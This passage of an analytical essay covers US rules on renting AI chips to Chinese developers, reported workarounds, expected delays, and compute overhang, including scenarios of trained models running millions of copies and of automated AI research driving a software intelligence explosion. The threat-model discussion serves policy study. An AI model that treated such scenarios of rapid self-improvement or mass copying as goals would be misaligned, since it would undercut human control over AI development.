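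A Chinese developer could stay below the limit and still repeat nearly any experiment in Barnett's catalogue. Typical experiments of 2024 in that catalogue needed 10^23 operations, which 760 such chips would perform in about four days at 40% of full speed. Running without a break, the same chips would take about five months to provide the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3. But the rule makes it much harder to rent the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier model needs. If new methods take little compute to find but a lot to exploit, the controls now hinder exploiting them more than finding them.

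The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Data centres may keep providing compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees, but operators would have to keep customers from using the same chips to train language models. According to ChinaTalk, the text does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

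Under BIS guidance of 1 December, some operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and Chinese companies are already looking for ways around it. According to the Hindustan Times, these include renting compute in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious Chinese ties, and leasing it through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan. But such arrangements are risky, and large clusters are hard to find.

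### First reports of delays

Chinese developers reported trouble within days. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions might delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but that interval could exceed a year if it lost all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with the company's operations cited by VOA.

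The rule probably didn't cause all of these delays. A model due in November and late by the 26th was probably already behind schedule when the rule took effect on the 19th, especially since existing providers still had three months to apply for licences. Companies may also prefer to blame Washington for delays with other causes. The forecasts of slower releases in 2027 are more informative, because they depend on compute that the developers still have but expect to lose.

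China's own chip industry can replace only a small part of that compute soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1–2% of American production. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That forecast is consistent with the low output estimates, because a country that buys few foreign chips can make most of the chips it uses and still have very little compute.

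Domestic chips also have to be good enough for training. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. It also reports that Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

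### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimates America's compute advantage over China under two American policies. In the first, President Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. The advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold or threefold by 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. In the second, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales. The advantage in 2027 is 12-fold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly, but fivefold if it grows quickly. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

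These large differences in compute amount to modest differences in time. If both sides share methods and keep increasing their compute fivefold a year, going from sixfold to twelvefold adds two to three months to China's lag. The difference between Rhodium's two outcomes for 2030 under strict enforcement, 17-fold and fivefold, amounts to four to five months. ChinaTalk expects the November rule alone to add about six months to the US lead. In the simple model, a single loss of a third of China's frontier-usable compute adds only one or two months, so a six-month gain would require the rule to slow later growth as well. That is possible, since the Institute for Progress had forecast growth from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and 2.8 million of that total was rented compute. Without it, the total would reach only 6.0 million.

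According to Rhodium's analysis, whether a lead of a few months justifies the controls depends on how quickly AI research is automated. If AI systems soon build their successors without human help, a short lead at the right moment could become decisive. If automation arrives gradually, the controls may mainly speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

### What 2027 could show

The competing explanations imply different lags at the end of 2027. The table starts from a lag of 6.5 months and uses the same two rates of algorithmic progress as before, threefold and tenfold a year. The last row assumes that the 16-fold compute gap is right and that distillation explains the whole difference between the lag this gap implies and the observed lag.

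| Assumption about 2027 | Lag at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers find enough private efficiency gains to offset the loss of compute | 6.5 months or less |
| Both sides share methods, and the compute gap doubles once | 9 to 10 months |
| Both sides share methods, and the largest Chinese training runs stop growing for a year | 11 to 14 months |
| Distillation had kept the lag short and now stops, with no change in compute | 8.5 to 12 months |

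The range for distillation overlaps both ranges for lost compute. A lag of ten months, for example, could mean either that the compute gap had doubled or that distillation had stopped. The two effects are also hard to separate because American developers cracked down on distillation shortly before the government closed the rental market. Gains that grow with scale would also be hard to detect, unless the controls stopped Chinese compute from growing.

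Models released in the first months of 2027 will mostly come from training that began before the rule, on chips that developers could still rent. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, which will further delay the rule's effect. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, the most advanced American model at the time, in early 2027, and Zhipu's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". If Tang is right, that will be weak evidence of whether the new controls work.

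Comparing two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, would be a cleaner test. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. Moonshot and Zhipu face the same crackdown on distillation, and both are start-ups without a large business to pay for a stockpile. If rented compute was important, Moonshot should fall behind Zhipu during 2027. If they keep pace with each other and with American developers, rented compute probably mattered less than ChinaTalk argues. But with only two companies, one good idea at either could reverse the result.

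Barnett predicts that export controls won't slow algorithmic research in China, while Josephson predicts that they will make the largest discoveries harder. The lag between finished models isn't a good test of these predictions, because it depends on both the quality of the methods and the compute used to train the models. Researchers would have to measure, at several scales, the compute multipliers of the methods that Chinese developers publish in 2027, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

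The controls could look useless only because they were weakly enforced. A steady lag behind the American frontier would be evidence against the controls only if Chinese developers had lost access to the chips they rent. Outsiders could check this from licence decisions, customs data and evidence of which chips a model used, of the kind DePue found. Domestic chips create a similar ambiguity. If V5 comes close to the American frontier, DeepSeek may have found better algorithms, or Huawei may have supplied more compute than outsiders expected. The number of operations in V5's training run would help distinguish these two explanations, and DeepSeek published enough to calculate that number for V3.

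## Whether one new idea could put existing compute to sudden use

A training cap or a ban on chip sales leaves developers with the chips they already have. If someone found a method that needed a hundredth of the compute, those chips could soon do what people had expected to take years of further investment. People worried about this before neural networks became the dominant approach to AI, and the argument has changed a lot since then.

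### From missing software to spare chips

A common forecast in 2010 was that computers would soon exceed the processing power of the human brain, that suitable software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg examined this forecast in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress may have depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

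They concluded that an early arrival of human-level AI would be gradual and a late one abrupt. If hardware holds AI back, the first such system will appear as soon as somebody can afford it. It will use nearly all its developers' compute, so they will have to wait for more chips before they can run many copies. If software holds AI back, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough. Once someone finds the missing idea, developers will be able to run many copies at once, or a much faster version.

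Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the spare hardware a "computing overhang". They imagined AIs spreading across it until the AIs outnumbered people, and thinking perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than we do. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, gave a general formula for how fast a system improves, which is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it (reproduced in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*). Spare hardware lowers the difficulty, because a developer can improve the system just by giving it more chips.

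Today's situation fits neither of the 2010 cases. Leading developers buy or rent about as much compute as they can pay for, which resembles the hardware-limited case. But Sandberg compared the available hardware with the hardware needed to run an AI, and a neural network takes far more compute to train than to run. A company that can barely afford to train a system will therefore have enough chips to run a very large number of copies.

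The two kinds of overhang described earlier therefore matter at different times. A new idea could let developers get more out of existing chips before anyone has built a highly capable system. Spare capacity to run copies of that system or improve it further matters only once the system exists.

A jump before such a system exists would matter most for compute thresholds. It could happen only if developers are limited more by ideas than by chips, there are already more chips than the new idea needs, the idea runs well on those chips, and developers can move quickly from a small test to a full-sized training run.

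### How much compute is available

Suppose a highly capable system would take 10^28 FLOP to train with present methods. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 35% of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, 100,000 H100s would then deliver

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

At that rate the system would take nine years to train. An idea with a compute multiplier of 100 would cut the requirement to 10^26 FLOP, and the same cluster could finish in 33 days.

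Clusters of this size already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and an Amazon campus in Indiana has about 500,000. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. The table shows how long the 10^28 FLOP task would take on three amounts of hardware if each chip ran at 35% of 10^15 operations a second.

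| Compute multiplier of the idea | FLOP still needed | One machine with 8 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 870,000 H100s (half of OpenAI's total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^28 | 113,000 years | 9 years | 12 to 13 months |
| 100 | 10^26 | 1,100 years | 33 days | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 10^24 | 11 years | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000,000 | 10^22 | 41 days | 5 minutes | Half a minute |

The shortest times in the table are unrealistic because a training run adjusts the parameters in successive steps, which can't all be done at once however many chips are used. But the table shows how the size of the multiplier affects who could use the idea. With a factor of 100, only an organisation with a very large cluster could use it, while with a factor of a million, anyone with one good machine could, and no compute threshold or chip control would stop them.

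The world as a whole has much more compute. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The figure would be 12 million if new chips took six months to go into service instead of three. All 16 million could do the 10^28 FLOP task in three weeks if they could work together, but they can't, because they are spread across many companies and locations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated peak speed, and real performance can be quite different.

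Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the computing capacity in operation. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The remaining 10 million or so H100-equivalents were used to select advertisements and social-media posts, run smaller developers' models, generate images and video, and perform many other tasks.

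### Chips that are already busy

Almost all of these chips are already in use, unlike the idle hardware in the 2010 argument. One participant in the 2014 reading group raised a related objection to Bostrom. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly replace good software, developers will already be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI, so they will have used up most of the overhang by then.

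This has largely come true, but chips already in use can be switched to other work. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second xAI data centre for up to $15 billion a year. Demand from developers also helped raise the price of renting chips by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. A company with a much better method could outbid other users, though negotiating and moving the work would take time.

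A developer could act on a new idea sooner by using the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of the models it released. If other developers divide their compute similarly, as Epoch AI believes, each could postpone other projects and start a much larger training run than usual without buying or renting more chips.

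The leading laboratories are also taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two start with 20% of it and quadruple their own compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. That would leave few chips to rent from others, but the companies best placed to exploit a new idea would control far more of them.

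A hundredfold multiplier would also be worth only 14 to 20 months of ordinary progress, because effective compute already grows 15- to 50-fold a year at the rates used earlier. An idea would need a multiplier of about 760,000 to bring forward five years of progress at the slower rate.

### One trained model, many copies

The overhang after the first highly capable system doesn't require a new idea. It arises because training a neural network takes six operations per parameter for each token, while running it takes two. The chips that trained a model could therefore process three times as many tokens in the same length of time when running it, if they worked as efficiently as they did in training.

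Suppose the 10^26 FLOP run produces a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token. Each token then takes 2 × 10^12 operations, so the 100,000 H100s, which deliver 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, can process 17.5 million tokens a second. If a copy works at roughly human speed when it processes ten tokens a second, the cluster can run 1.75 million copies. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster would still run 175,000 copies.

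Muehlhauser and Bostrom's scenario, in which AIs outnumber people, would require a smaller model or more chips. On the same assumptions, all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation could support between 28 million and 280 million copies. For the copies to outnumber the world's population of about 8 billion, even at full efficiency, the model would have to use fewer than about 35 billion parameters per token.

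The copies could achieve less than their number suggests. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred thousand of them would be less useful than a hundred thousand people with different skills. If the copies do AI research, they also need chips for their experiments. The developer would have to take the chips away from paying customers or from training the next model. Even so, a company that finished such a system could put an enormous workforce to use within weeks, which Shulman and Sandberg expected only if software arrived late.

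### Whether a new method would suit the chips

AI chips are fast at multiplying large tables of numbers, and existing methods rely heavily on this. A method that worked in many small steps, each depending on the result of the last, would leave most of the chip idle. If it used 1% of the chip's peak speed instead of 35%, cutting the number of operations a hundredfold would make training only about three times faster.

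Researchers will probably test the next important idea on the chips they have. A method that runs badly on those chips will look slow in its first experiments, and its inventors may drop it or change it until it runs better. So the ideas that succeed are likely to suit existing hardware reasonably well. A method designed for quite different hardware, such as chips that imitate nerve cells, would have to wait for factories to make that hardware, and existing chips would be of little use for it.

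Programmers also need time to learn how to use hardware well. Someone in the 2014 reading group quoted Mark Cerny, who led the design of Sony's PlayStation 4, as saying that developers had spent eight years learning to use the previous model's unusual processor in depth. Such delays slow the first use of a new method, but they also mean that the first version is probably inefficient, so its developers can keep getting more from the same chips for years.

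### How long past ideas took to exploit

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 how much a very large one could do. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 13,000 times as much as the larger translation model in the 2017 paper.

A shortage of chips explains little of this three-year delay. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo, the Go program described earlier, on 2,000 Nvidia V100s in 2018. At 20 to 35% of peak speed, those chips could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 in six to ten weeks. So a compute overhang for the Transformer already existed in 2018, and nobody used it for about two years.

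Developers didn't yet know that such a large run would be worth the money. They also had to collect enough text and write software that could split a huge model across many chips. OpenAI built two smaller models first, GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, and each success gave it a reason to pay for a larger model. Since the Transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute, the early results gave only a faint idea of what it could do.

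Reasoning training spread much faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one in January 2025. DeepSeek could move quickly because it had already trained a large language model and only had to add a further stage of training. The new idea could therefore be applied to existing models as well as existing chips. The four months between the releases don't include the time OpenAI spent developing the method in private, so the change may have looked more sudden from outside than it was.

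Reasoning training could not have had the same effect much earlier. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects that it would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, as would training on human feedback. Researchers could have thought of either method at small scale, and in some cases did, but they had to scale up to find out whether it worked. The gain was also limited. Ho's rough figure of tenfold on some tests equals seven to ten months of ordinary progress at the two rates used above.

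Developers could probably exploit an advance as important as the Transformer in less than three years, because they now have the clusters, software and money, and they expect larger models to perform better. They would still need to test it at intermediate scales. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If a laboratory needs three tests of about a month each, then a month for the final run, the whole process takes at least four months. That would give a legislature little time to respond, and the public might hear nothing until the process was over.

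### The case for a new paradigm

The strongest reason to expect something larger is that current methods may be very far from the best possible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett places new AI paradigms at the far end of a range that starts with ordinary algorithmic progress. He calls it speculative, but says a dramatically more efficient paradigm could make training thresholds obsolete, and he rates this as almost impossible to reverse. Steven Byrnes expects a future paradigm that learns more like the human brain and needs far less compute than language models do.

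The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on little power. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human, who uses about 100 watts. The 1.9 gigawatts available to OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025 would therefore match the power use of 19 million people.

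The brain's energy use is a poor guide to how much compute a brain-like program would need. Nerve cells and chips work so differently that a method that is efficient in one may be wasteful in the other. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce the brain. It shows that large improvements are possible, but not that researchers are close to finding them or would find most of them in one step.

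Past evidence suggests that algorithms improve through many steps rather than one large jump. The chess record and Katja Grace's survey, both described earlier, show few large jumps. Even a very large improvement can build up gradually. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. It attributed a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms, which averages only about a twofold improvement a year over the fifteen years.

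Bostrom's book suggests that AI might be different because a project could have everything it needs except one key insight, and its performance would leap when the insight arrived. A participant in the reading group replied that this is conceivable but rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any technology. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike current ones that it does nothing useful until it is complete, but admitted that someone would still have to explain the discontinuity.

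Neural networks overtook hand-engineered vision programs abruptly in 2012, but LeCun's network had read postal codes more than twenty years earlier. This suggests that the next paradigm already exists in some modest form, or will spend a while in one. That would give observers some warning, though they might not know which of many modest methods to watch. Ho also argues that if enormous gains on fixed compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them by now.

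### Many ideas from automated researchers

A sudden gain on existing chips could also come from many improvements rather than a single idea. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and find better designs, training methods and data, which make the next systems better researchers. The loop would not have to wait for new chips, and if it were strong enough, many ordinary compute multipliers might arrive within a year.

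When AI systems do AI research, more efficient systems supply more research from the same chips, which raises efficiency further. Economists describe the strength of this feedback with a number r, the returns to software research. When cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI systems rises by a factor of 2^r. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, because r determines whether doubling effort more than doubles efficiency.

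Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many are too low because they assume that compute requirements fall threefold a year, while his own best guess is tenfold. He says correcting this would raise r several-fold, but on the definition above r would only about double, because ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. He also thinks the estimates are biased upward because they credit researchers with gains that came from training larger models, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those gains.

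He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but gives about a 15% chance to a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Better data might get around the bottleneck, since automated researchers could perhaps build better training tasks without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues judge that current feedback loops are not strong enough to cause a software intelligence explosion.

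Experiments need chips too, which may limit how much extra researchers can contribute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a standard formula from economics. If research labour L and compute for experiments C matter equally, and both are 1 today, the pace of progress is

(½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If C stays fixed and L grows without limit, the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this limit is 32, close to the maximum of about 30 that Forethought gives. For ρ = −0.5 it is 4, and for ρ = −1 it is 2.

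Whether compute prevents a sudden change therefore depends heavily on how much it limits the pace of software progress, which nobody has measured well. A limit of thirty times the current pace would still allow a year of progress in 12 days, which would hardly reassure a regulator. If the limit is twice the current pace, a compute threshold could become outdated in half the time, which is serious but manageable. Progress would approach either limit only with an enormous number of capable automated researchers.

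*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a scenario at the upper end. It starts with 30,000 AIs that match the best human experts in every part of AI research and think 30 times as fast, equivalent to 900,000 experts working at human speed. By the figures above, one large cluster could easily run that many. A millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years' progress at tenfold a year, might then turn them into 30 million superintelligent researchers. The scenario shows what a strong feedback loop could do with existing chips, but it assumes that AI has already automated all of AI research, which may be the hardest part.

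More effort doesn't always bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but according to the reading-group notes, this had surprisingly little effect on several measures of the technology's progress. Energy research depends on factories and slow physical tests, though, while many AI experiments finish in hours, so the comparison is only a mild reason to doubt that more effort would speed up AI progress.

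### Would a pause make the jump worse?

Some people cite the overhang to argue against pausing AI development. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, the end of the pause could bring many years of progress at once. They think it would be safer to build the most capable systems as early as possible, while those systems still need most of the available hardware. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in 2023.

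MIRI replies that rapid development does not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms that let a thousand better AIs run on the same hardware. And if training takes most of the compute, the chips used for it can run copies of the AI as soon as training ends. MIRI also denies that developers learn how to make AI systems safe by encountering ever smarter ones as early as possible. It adds that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to limit the overhang.

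Events since 2022 support part of this reply. ChatGPT's success set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the following two years. If faster progress makes companies buy more chips, racing ahead adds to the hardware that a later idea could put to use.

The size of the jump a pause would create depends on what else stops. The table assumes a two-year pause in large training runs. It also assumes that, unless stopped too, the chip stock would triple each year, as it did in 2025, and compute requirements would fall three- to tenfold a year. The last column shows how much effective compute would grow during the pause.

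| What governments restrict for two years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Increase in available effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 9-fold | 9- to 100-fold | 81- to 900-fold |
| Large training runs and AI research | 9-fold | None | 9-fold |
| Large training runs and chip production | None | 9- to 100-fold | 9- to 100-fold |
| All three | None | None | None |

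The largest figures are probably too high. Methods would improve more slowly if researchers could not test them in large runs, and companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models. Without a pause, the increase over the same two years would have been at least as large. So a pause delays the increase and may then compress it into a few months, but it doesn't make AI more capable by a given date than it would otherwise have been.

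Governments could soften that effect by raising the training cap in steps. If they tripled it every six months, for example, developers could use their accumulated chips only gradually. An overhang is most dangerous if the agreement collapses, because every developer could then use all its chips at once. That danger grows each year the cap lasts while factories keep making chips.

Limits on chip production would directly affect how many AI chips exist. If production stopped, the stock would shrink slowly, because AI chips generally last several years. If a fifth of them wore out or went out of use each year, about half would be left after three years. There would then be less hardware for trying a new training method and for running copies of the resulting model. But production limits would also restrict people who only want to use existing models, whereas the treaty plan described earlier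 would not limit how many chips factories make.

In 2010, Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer hardware, as a possible precaution against a late and sudden breakthrough, then asked who would want that. With spending on AI chips and data centres approaching $1 trillion a year, many more companies and investors now have a reason to oppose such a slowdown. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a training cap, but they would then have to keep control of the chips that accumulate under it.
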